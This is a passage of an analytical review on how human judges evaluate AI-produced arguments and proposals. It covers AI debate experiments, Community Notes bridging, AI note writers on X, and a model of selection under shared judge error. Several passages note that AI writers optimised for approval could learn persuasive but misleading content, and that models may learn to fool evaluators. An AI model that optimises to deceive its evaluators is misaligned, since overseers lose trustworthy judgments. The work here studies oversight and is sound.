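With all 324 people, the starting accuracy is close to 50 percent, so the first group's low start was probably random variation. The gain shrinks from 16 to 10 points, but the final accuracy is clearly above chance. The interval is somewhat too narrow because many people judged the same few topics. Final accuracy was ten points lower with consultancy than with debate, but even this difference is not statistically significant with only 80 people in the consultancy condition.

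Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4 percent right, with an interval of 49 to 67. Carro and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. That may be true in a narrow sense, since someone who learns from a debate that Concorde carried passengers can use that fact to answer another question about supersonic airliners. The experiment doesn't test whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, which is what Irving and Askell wanted to know.

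The answer key is another weak point. The researchers wrote the statements from published sources, and no specialists checked them. A specialist could reasonably dispute one general statement that counts as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs.

### Voting after a debate, and talking after it

Carro and colleagues also reanalyzed these answers by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counting their votes as if each group had been a panel. Of the 72 groups, the majority was right in 31 (43.1 percent) before the debate and in 45 (62.5 percent) after it.

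They also weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so one judge with a confidence of 90 outvotes two judges with 40 and 45. This weighting gave the right verdict in 47 of the 72 groups (65.3 percent), the best result in the human experiments but only two groups more than a plain majority vote.

Both final figures are above 50 percent by more than chance would easily explain (p is about 0.045 for the plain majority and 0.013 for the weighted vote, own calculations without a correction for testing several rules). Still, voting helped no more than the jury theorem predicts. If judges are each right 58.6 percent of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 62.8 percent of the time. The gain of 19 points looks larger than the gain for individuals partly because the judges started out below 50 percent, where a majority vote is right even less often than a single judge.

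The judges' initial beliefs still mattered a great deal. In half of the 72 groups, most members had begun with the right general belief, and after the debate the majority was right in 30 of those 36. In the other half, most members had begun with the wrong belief, and the debate brought the majority to the right verdict in only 15 of 36.

Discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy. The 127 people who talked with one another used a text chat for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among the 105 people who talked with two AI judges, each defending one of the answers, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a difference of three people.

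This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, in which groups estimated numbers and could pool what different members knew. The people in the chat had all just read the same debate, so they may have had little new to tell one another.

Before discussion, more confident people were more often right. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent overall. A hospital could therefore ask specialists when a panel is hesitant. It should record both votes and confidence before any discussion. Otherwise, a vote weighted by confidence will include the extra confidence people gain from talking.

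### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues varied the diversity of panels only when the judges were AI systems. The pattern described earlier, in which correct minorities gave in more often on panels of similar judges, comes from these AI panels.

The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so the researchers instructed each one to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. Uniform panels consisted of copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each judge also received an invented demographic profile. In half the panels the judges told to hold the right belief had a majority of one, and in the other half they were one short. The table gives the share of individual AI judges who were right, which is not the same as the share of panels that reached a right verdict:

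| Panel | At the start | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three judges, diverse | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Of the changes in the table, only the rise from 58.3 to 64.3 percent on diverse panels of seven remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Half of that rise reversed a drop during the debate, so these judges finished just three points above where they had started.

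Models and profiles varied together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The improvement may also have had little to do with diversity. Discussion pulled judges towards their panel's majority. About half the judges on the uniform panels were right, so this pull was as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it. Judges on the diverse panels followed the false instructions less often, so more of them were right before discussion, and the pull towards the majority would then raise accuracy by itself.

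Minority judges also behaved differently on uniform and diverse panels, and majority pressure alone doesn't explain the difference. On uniform panels of three, minority judges who held the correct answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while those who held a wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7 percent of the time, a difference that is not significant after correction. On diverse panels of seven, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, and the reversal between uniform and diverse panels is significant for that size. A stronger model in the minority may argue better than a copy of the majority's model would.

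Requiring consensus seemed to reduce accuracy. On uniform panels of three, the share of correct verdicts fell significantly, from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. However, panels that failed to agree were counted as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, while the number of correct verdicts fell by 19 (own calculations), so the scoring rule may explain much of the loss.

When uniform panels of three voted, 53.8 percent reached the right verdict. The figure was 95.5 percent for panels where most members had been instructed to hold the right belief, and 12.1 percent for the others, so the vote mostly reproduced the belief the researchers had assigned. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three.

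Single AI judges that were not told to hold particular beliefs gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Small models did worse, partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83 percent of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42 percent when it came second.

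### Judges with opposite views of COVID-19

People know little about mirror molecules and have no reason to care. Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people had firm opinions. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played both debater and consultant, with sources to cite, and judges could ask questions between rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

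| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15 points for mainstream judges and five for sceptics, though the five-point gap could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate's benefit is most pronounced for people with mainstream views. But debate itself raised accuracy by seven points in both groups, and the groups differed in how consultancy affected their accuracy. The test of whether the gap between debate and consultancy differs between the two groups is also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

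Judges remained overconfident after both debate and consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and did worse after consultancy.

GPT-4o did better than people as a judge. When it was given a participant's profile and the debaters knew that profile, it was right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate.

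Judges' average accuracy in consultancy depends heavily on how often the researchers made the consultant defend a falsehood. Judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood (own calculation from the session counts). If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right four times in five, they would be right 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 37, or about 75 percent of the time, more often than after a debate. Consultancy would match debate if the adviser were right about 70 percent of the time. Good AI systems are right more often than that on many factual questions, so the realistic alternative to debate is much stronger than the consultancy in these experiments.

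### When the judges know what the AI thinks

An AI system that argues for the answer it prefers is called an open consultant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked whether people could improve on such a system's answers. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an OpenAI model they knew was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

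Participants scored 55 percent at first and 71 percent after talking with the model. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting all its original answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. That half scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the difference in improvement was not significant.

However, people who had read both sides were right more often when the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues had found something similar with AI judges, who became more accurate after seeing arguments for the other side when the model was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. A hospital might accept that trade-off if it fears adopting a harmful plan more than missing a good one.

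In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online, and were paid at least $17.50 per question. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to research. The list did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73 percent of the time, and those who didn't were right 74 percent of the time. Ten people who worked without any AI help also reached 73 percent.

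As people did their research, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that each correct detail people confirmed made them trust the conclusion more. A judge might look up chlorhexidine, find that it does kill bacteria as the AI system said, and become more confident in the system's whole forecast for the ward. Participants who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer showed the same tendency.

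This matters more for a panel than for one judge. If all nine judges know which plan the AI system recommends, they start out leaning toward it and may look for evidence to support it, which adds to their shared error. The hospital could withhold the recommendation until they have voted. A debate makes that easier because each side has an equally committed advocate.

### What an experiment on diverse human panels would need

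None of these studies compares a diverse panel with a uniform one after a debate. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with opposite views but had each of them judge alone. Carro and colleagues grouped people according to which belief the majority had held, and did not test the effect of making the group more mixed.

A direct test would have to define diversity as one measurable difference between judges. For example, the judges on some panels could all read the same background material on infection control, while each judge on the other panels reads different material of the same quality. Judges on both kinds of panel would need to be equally accurate on their own. Otherwise the diverse panels might do better only because their judges started out more accurate, as those on the diverse AI panels did.

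The questions would need known answers and plausible wrong ones, as in the tests Irving and Askell proposed. To test judges on forecasts as well as facts, the organisers could use finished projects whose results the judges haven't seen, such as the pairs of research methods that Wen and colleagues collected. Judges also have to read the debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the researchers kept each turn on screen for a minimum time and excluded people who read too fast.

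Each panel should vote before and after its discussion, to separate the effect of its composition from the effect of discussion. Some panels should answer without seeing the AI debate, and others after seeing only the answer that the AI system prefers. Without that last comparison, the experiment could show that debate works better than an AI consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time, and still leave open whether a hospital should use debate.

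The main obstacle is the number of panels needed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 percent accuracy, the organisers need about 356 verdicts from each kind of panel (own calculation). If each panel gave one verdict, then with 36 panels of each kind, half the number of groups that Carro and colleagues formed, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 30 points. If each panel had nine people and judged ten questions, 36 panels of each kind would be enough to detect the 10-point difference. That would take 648 people in all, and somewhat more if panels that fail on one question tend to fail on others. Finding people with particular beliefs would add to the cost. Rahman and colleagues started with 650 candidates to get 68 judges, and at that rate the organisers would have to screen about 6,200 people to get 648.

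## What happens when a proposal needs approval from people who usually disagree?

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Researchers call this kind of aggregation rule "bridging". Bridging is good at holding back partisan notes, but there is much less evidence that it holds back false ones.

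### From a proposed note to a public one

On X, volunteers write notes, which are short, sourced texts that correct a misleading post or add context. Other volunteers, whom X calls raters, judge each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, but only people may rate them.

A new note has the status "needs more ratings", and only volunteers can see it. As ratings arrive, software recalculates its score. If the note reaches "helpful" status, X displays it under the post for everyone. Most notes never reach that status. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached agreement, for or against, on only 11.5 percent of notes.

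The system is far larger than any experiment on judging. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by about 1.1 million people, after removing notes and raters with very few ratings. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

### Separating broad approval from partisan approval

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule, which they developed at Twitter when Community Notes was still called Birdwatch. Software predicts how rater u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

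predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the overall mean.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, meaning how readily this person calls notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness, and it alone decides the note's status.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software infers raters' viewpoints only from their ratings. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce all past ratings, so people who have rated the same notes alike get similar viewpoint numbers. In practice, negative viewpoint numbers on X correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right.

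Suppose 70 percent of raters belong to one side and 30 percent to the other. The first note pleases 90 percent of the larger side and 10 percent of the smaller one, while the second pleases 65 percent of both:

| | Larger side | Smaller side | Plain average | Halfway between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 90% | 10% | 66% | 50% |
| Second note | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A plain average ranks the first note higher. It would rank the second higher if the larger side made up less than about 69 percent of raters, so the result depends on which raters happen to take part.

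In the bridging model, suppose raters on the larger side have a viewpoint of +1 and the others −1, μ is 0.5, and nobody is unusually lenient. The first note has a helpfulness of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.4, which gives 90 percent (0.5 + 0.4) on the larger side and 10 percent (0.5 − 0.4) on the other. The second note has a helpfulness of 0.15 and a viewpoint of 0. Bridging therefore ranks the second note higher, and the size of the majority hardly affects this result.

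Often only one side has rated a note, so the software has no direct evidence of how the other side would rate it. Wojcik and colleagues handled this with penalties that keep all the estimates close to zero. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03), so the software attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can. If ten raters with a viewpoint of +1 all call a note helpful, the note gets a viewpoint of about 0.42 and a helpfulness of only 0.08, which add up to 0.5. If five of the ten come from each side, viewpoint can't explain their agreement, and almost all of the 0.5 counts as helpfulness (own calculations).

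In the 2022 version, a note needed a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear in public, and one at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful. The second note in the example, at 0.15, would still need more ratings. With μ at 0.5, a note reaches 0.40 only if approval averages 90 percent across the two sides. A note that everyone on one side likes would still need approval from 80 percent of the other (own calculation). The formula alone would let strong support on one side make up for weak support on the other, but the high threshold prevents this. X has since added further models and checks, including a limit on how far a note's viewpoint may be from zero.

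### Did bridging choose better notes?

Before adopting bridging, Twitter selected notes that at least 84 percent of raters had called helpful. Wojcik and colleagues compared the two rules by showing Twitter users misleading posts, some with a note and some without. Notes chosen by the old rule made people 22 percent less likely to agree with the post, and notes chosen by bridging made them 41 percent less likely. Twitter had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. A later survey with new notes found a 26 percent reduction.

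The bridging notes also seemed more helpful to people than those chosen by the older methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. But nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans. The volunteers who rate notes are not a representative sample, so a note that bridges the two sides among them may not do so among the public.

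Lower agreement with a post is a good sign only if the note is correct, because a persuasive note with a false correction would also reduce agreement.

### AI writers in live use

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, xAI's Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was justified and wrote it. The system declined to write a note about 36 percent of the time, mostly because the post did not seem misleading. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The AI notes were labeled, so raters could know that an AI had written them.

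On average, these shares of a note's raters called it helpful:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 68% | 11 |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| Right | 73% | 67% | 6 |

AI notes did better in all three groups, but the evidence is weaker for right-leaning raters. Their preference for AI notes shrinks to about one point in a model that accounts for each rater's leniency and each note's overall appeal. Another version of the model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, implies that raters beyond about 0.55 on the right preferred human notes, while AI notes kept their advantage on the left out to about −1 (own calculations from the published coefficients). A smooth curve can be wrong at its ends, so this is only a hint that strongly right-leaning raters were less impressed.

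Raters' optional tags suggest why the AI notes did well. Raters more often tagged AI notes as having good sources (58 percent versus 51) and less often as argumentative or biased (15 percent versus 22). But they also more often tagged AI notes as not needed (37 percent versus 26). The system sometimes took jokes and opinions literally and corrected them.

### Better ratings, but fewer notes shown

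Of the AI notes, 13.1 percent reached helpful status, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. Timing seems to be the main reason. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but an AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged it. When both wrote about the same post, 66 percent of the human notes came first. Early notes are visible for longer, and the human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. A note with few ratings has a lower score because the penalty pulls its helpfulness towards zero, and it takes more ratings to offset that.

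Li and Bakker tried several ways to remove this disadvantage. In the strictest, they kept only ratings by people who had rated every note on the same post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. They then ran the scoring software again.

| Notes included | AI notes that reach helpful status | Human notes that do |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
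| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Scored only by common raters | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The percentages in the last row are low because few ratings per note remain. Among common raters, AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18), a statistically significant difference.

When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the two ratings were equal 71 percent of the time. When the ratings differed, people preferred the AI note 54.4 percent of the time. By the platform's own scores, AI notes beat human notes on the same post in 52.3 percent of comparisons. That share falls to 46.4 percent if every post counts equally, regardless of how many human notes it has. I think the two were about equally good in direct comparison, and that timing explains most of the gap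 in helpful status. But only 1.1 percent of AI notes ended up with "not helpful" status, compared with 4.1 percent of human notes, and the difference remained among notes with many ratings.

The writer used small, cheap models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### One AI system writes half the visible notes

AI accounts soon wrote a much larger share of the notes. In an early count reported in Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center at Columbia University found eight AI accounts, which wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day. In May 2026 the news site Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of the notes.

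*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and comes from the platform itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which built and released the software, called the Community Writer. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that reached helpful status, but its notes received only 22 percent of all ratings. It therefore produced almost four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined (own calculation: (52/22) / (48/78)).

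It achieves this by predicting what raters will approve. The process has four stages:

1. A model trained on past notes estimates whether a post is likely to get a helpful note from anyone, and drops the rest.
2. Two versions of Grok draft notes. One of them had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
3. Further models check the drafts. One predicts whether a note will reach helpful status, another compares it with recent successes and failures, and a third checks sources against screenshots.
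4. After publication, another model looks at the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

In the largest stream of posts, the first stage cut 682,889 posts to 116,649. The system drafted notes for 76,787 of these and submitted notes for 8,981, of which 946 ended up with a helpful note. Human raters therefore saw notes for fewer than one in eight of the posts with drafts. They still decide which notes the public sees, but they choose only among those that software has selected on the basis of earlier ratings.

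Early deletion saves raters' time, but it also gives the first few raters a lot of influence. The deletion model partly accounts for this by counting ratings from the left, the centre and the right separately.

X also limits how much an AI writer may submit, and applies the same rules to its own system. A writer first has to pass automatic checks on 50 notes. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

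According to Miller and colleagues, the number of notes reaching helpful status each day grew by 86 percent after AI writers joined. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had only AI notes and 30 percent had only human ones, so each kind of writer covers posts that the other misses. The researchers were staff evaluating their own product, and they measured approval without checking whether the notes were correct.

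### When raters help to rewrite the note

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. An AI system drafts a note, raters can rate it and suggest changes, and the system then decides whether to write a new version. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions up to May 2026, on 10,600 posts, in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

One language model sorted the suggestions, and another judged which ones the system had adopted. The most common kind, at 40 percent, challenged a factual claim. Another 21 percent were mainly about whether the post needed a note at all. The system adopted 38 percent of suggestions that criticised a source, but only about 1 percent of those that made a value judgment. This difference seems right for a question of fact, but in a dispute over what people can accept, the value judgments might be the most important comments.

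Later versions of notes scored higher than first drafts, and notes revised more often improved more. Adopting a challenge to the main claim was associated with a rise of 0.085 in the helpfulness score. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller gains.

Some of this improvement may be due to chance. The system replaces poorly rated versions more readily than well-rated ones, and a version that scored badly partly through bad luck will tend to be followed by one that scores higher, even if the text is no better. The lowest-scoring versions did improve most, a pattern that chance would also produce. To measure the effect of feedback, X would have to ignore the suggestions on a random selection of notes.

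Even after revision, only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes in the same period. They attracted a median of five raters, although a note generally needs about ten ratings to become helpful. Only 41 percent of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each revision has to be rated almost from the beginning. But 77 percent of the posts had no other note, and some of these may have been harder to check. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, using people who rated both to estimate how much the change mattered.

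### Can a helpful note be wrong?

The bridging formula doesn't measure truth. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and they can check its sources, but the formula doesn't account for whether they did. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) warn that AI writers trained for high scores might learn to write persuasive notes with plausible but misleading evidence. The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes, support AI writers on the condition that only people rate the notes.

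Published notes have been accurate where experts checked them. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97 percent were entirely accurate. That is strong evidence, but it covers only one subject, on which good medical sources exist, and it predates the AI writers. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, however, reports that raters disproportionately marked notes as helpful when the note writers used them for debate or opinion.

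Li and Bakker's results give another reason for caution. Among ratings that were not fully positive, people tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24 percent versus 23 percent). The AI notes did better on sources and tone, which can impress judges who haven't checked the claims. Neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues asked independent fact-checkers to test the AI notes. Having specialists check a random sample of approved notes would measure accuracy much better than collecting more ratings.

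### Mistakes that both sides make

Bridging protects against errors that appeal to only one side. If a false note favors the left, left-leaning raters will like it and right-leaning raters won't, and the software will attribute the difference to viewpoint. But if a false note convinces 95 percent of both sides, its helpfulness in the earlier example is 0.45, and X would publish it. This is another case of shared error, since people with opposing politics can still trust the same misleading photograph or misunderstand the same statistic.

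A filter in the 2022 version could make this worse. It excluded raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66 percent of the time. Together with a similar filter for people who wrote poor notes, it removed about half of all raters. The filter helps against careless or malicious raters, but someone who often recognises errors that most people miss would also look unreliable, like the informed judges whom Crowd-BT counted as perverse.

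Agreement between opponents is better evidence than the same amount of agreement among allies, because it rules out a common source of error, shared partisan bias. The advantage is larger when more of the mistakes are partisan. Partisan bias may cause most mistakes about a disputed election claim, but probably very few about the dose of an antiseptic.

### True notes that never appear

A rule that requires both sides to approve also lets either side block a note. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that 74 percent of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that the rule can suppress fact-checks on politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear.

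Raters can be divided by more than politics. The original model represents each viewpoint with a single number, because a second one added little when Wojcik and colleagues tried it on their small dataset. With far more data, Andreou and Sirivianos found a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news media. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Adding a second number to the model would not get the most divisive notes published, because their helpfulness scores stay just as low. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them.

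Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss some good notes because they thought displaying a bad one was worse, since a few bad notes could ruin the system's reputation with one side. But missing good notes is also harmful. Earlier research that Andreou and Sirivianos cite found that when some false headlines carry warnings, people find the unmarked ones more believable.

Organised groups can also try to exploit a requirement for broad approval. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that had made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the followers caused the change. The Tow Center found at least 20 other similar appeals by two channels.

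Ordinary disagreement can have the same effect. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the scoring software without the ratings of people with dissimilar views, and scores rose most for notes that X had displayed and later withdrawn. Those people may have stopped one-sided notes or vetoed true ones, and finding out which requires checking the withdrawn notes.

### The limits of volunteers' time

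AI systems can write almost any number of notes, but every rating takes a person's time. In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes that still needed more ratings had fewer than ten, too few in practice to earn helpful status. Andreou and Sirivianos report that a minority of raters cast most of the ratings, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) links such a minority to changes in how stable the results are.

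The shortage of raters affects small languages most. X publishes 7.8 percent of Greek notes, compared with 10.9 percent of notes overall. But when Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 percent. The rule itself doesn't put Greek notes at a disadvantage, and more raters would probably solve the problem.

Miller and colleagues respond to the shortage by submitting fewer weak notes and deleting failures early. Li and colleagues suggest showing raters a few different notes instead of many near-copies, and reusing an approved note when the same claim appears in another post. Reuse would save the most time, but a correction that fits one post can be wrong or unnecessary under a slightly different one.

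By March 2026, 27 AI accounts had enrolled as Community Notes writers, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Indicator objects that a tiny group of operators now has power meant for the community. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that people clearly value notes from AI. High ratings support him, but they cover only the posts and languages the operators chose.

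### Bridging on a panel of nine

The hospital can't copy the model on X, because its judges have no history of past ratings from which software could learn who usually disagrees with whom. It can use groups it already knows instead. Suppose the panel consists of six nurses and three former patients, and each says whether a plan is acceptable:

| Plan | Nurses who accept it | Patients who accept it | Plain average | Average of the two groups |
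|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate carriers | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 50% |
| Patients wash themselves, with help on request | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 67% |

Both plans get six votes out of nine, but the second scores higher when the groups have equal weight because it has support from both. With only three patients, one changed vote moves the patients' approval rate by 33 percentage points, so the hospital should ask many more patients before relying on that rate.

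The hospital also has to decide which disagreement the plan should bridge. A plan that both nurses and patients accept may still divide people who trust the hospital from people who don't, and counting approval separately for nurses and patients won't show that division.

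## Does the verdict hold when proposals are selected to win approval?

Before human raters see notes from X's own AI writer, software trained on past ratings selects the ones that seem likely to win their approval. A hospital could similarly have an AI system write a hundred plans and adopt the one that judges like best. Choosing from so many favors better plans, but it also favors plans that judges overrate.

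### Is judging easier than producing?

Much of the hope for human panels rests on the idea that people can recognise good work they could not have done themselves. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this idea in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do most of the research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), while human researchers concentrated on evaluating that research.

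Leike points out that most computer scientists believe many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare phones without being able to build one. He thinks academic research is also easier to evaluate than to produce. A paper for the NeurIPS conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject.

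That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time (own calculation: 0.25² + 0.75²), and because agreement is evidence of reliability, not accuracy. Leike argues more convincingly that if people couldn't judge alignment research, they couldn't recognise a solution found by a human colleague either.

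Leike also names exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. Buyers can't test food supplements at home, and the market is full of poor ones. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and reviewing code may be harder than writing it if the reviewer can't run it. When Leike used the signature example again in a recorded talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a listener pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because they are very hard to forge and anyone can verify them. So the answer depends partly on whether a proposal comes with something the judge can check.

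### How many convincing proposals are correct?

A reader of Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it.

One version of the objection is based on the number of convincing proposals that are wrong. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would convince a reviewer and that only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A proposal drawn at random from the convincing ones would have a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. Selecting further for convincingness wouldn't improve those odds, so something else has to guide the writer towards correct proposals.

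But nobody draws proposals at random. The same count would apply to human researchers, yet their convincing papers are often correct because the researchers were trying to solve the problem. The count also depends on the review. A false plan that passes ten minutes of reading may fail after a week's work by informed critics, and as review becomes more thorough, writing a good plan eventually becomes easier than writing a bad one that passes.

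The two sides therefore disagree mostly about where proposals come from. Leike's everyday examples involve work that people made to be used, while the objection concerns work selected for its effect on the judge. Leike accepts that any measure of research quality can be optimised too far, and expects models to eventually learn to fool their evaluators, but he thinks such measures can still be useful for a while.

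How long they stay useful depends on the subject. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research:

- In the first, a number measures success, such as how well a model predicts text.
- The second is ordinary science, in which researchers have to interpret results but can test an interpretation with a new experiment or a formal proof.
- The third is conceptual work, such as philosophy or overall strategy, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

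Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating the first two kinds, because science has a good record of reaching agreement, and most worried about the third, where disagreements persist. The hospital's plans belong to the second kind in principle, since trials can test them. But the nine judges have to decide before any trial, so in practice they are doing what Carlsmith calls conceptual evaluation.

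### A model of selection

A simple model shows how much selection can achieve. Let a panel's average approval of a proposal be

approval = quality + shared error + individual error.

Adding judges to a panel averages out their individual errors but not the error they share. Suppose quality, shared error and individual error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Quality and shared error each have a variance of 1 across proposals, and one judge's individual error has a variance of 4, so the average individual error of n judges has a variance of 4/n. A proposal with a quality of 0 is then average, and one with a quality of 1 is one standard deviation better.

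An AI system writes 100 proposals and a panel of 25 adopts the one it likes best. Three steps give the expected quality of the winner:

1. The variance of approval is 1 + 1 + 4/25 = 2.16, so its standard deviation is 1.47.
2. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's approval is therefore about 2.51 × 1.47 = 3.69.
3. With normal distributions, quality makes up the same share of the winner's approval, on average, as it does of the variance. That share is 1/2.16, or 46 percent, and 46 percent of 3.69 is 1.71.

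For any number of judges, the three steps combine into

expected quality = 2.51 / √(2 + 4/n).

If the judges have no shared error, the 2 becomes a 1. These are the results (own calculations):

| Judges | Quality of the winner | The same without shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | 2.5 |

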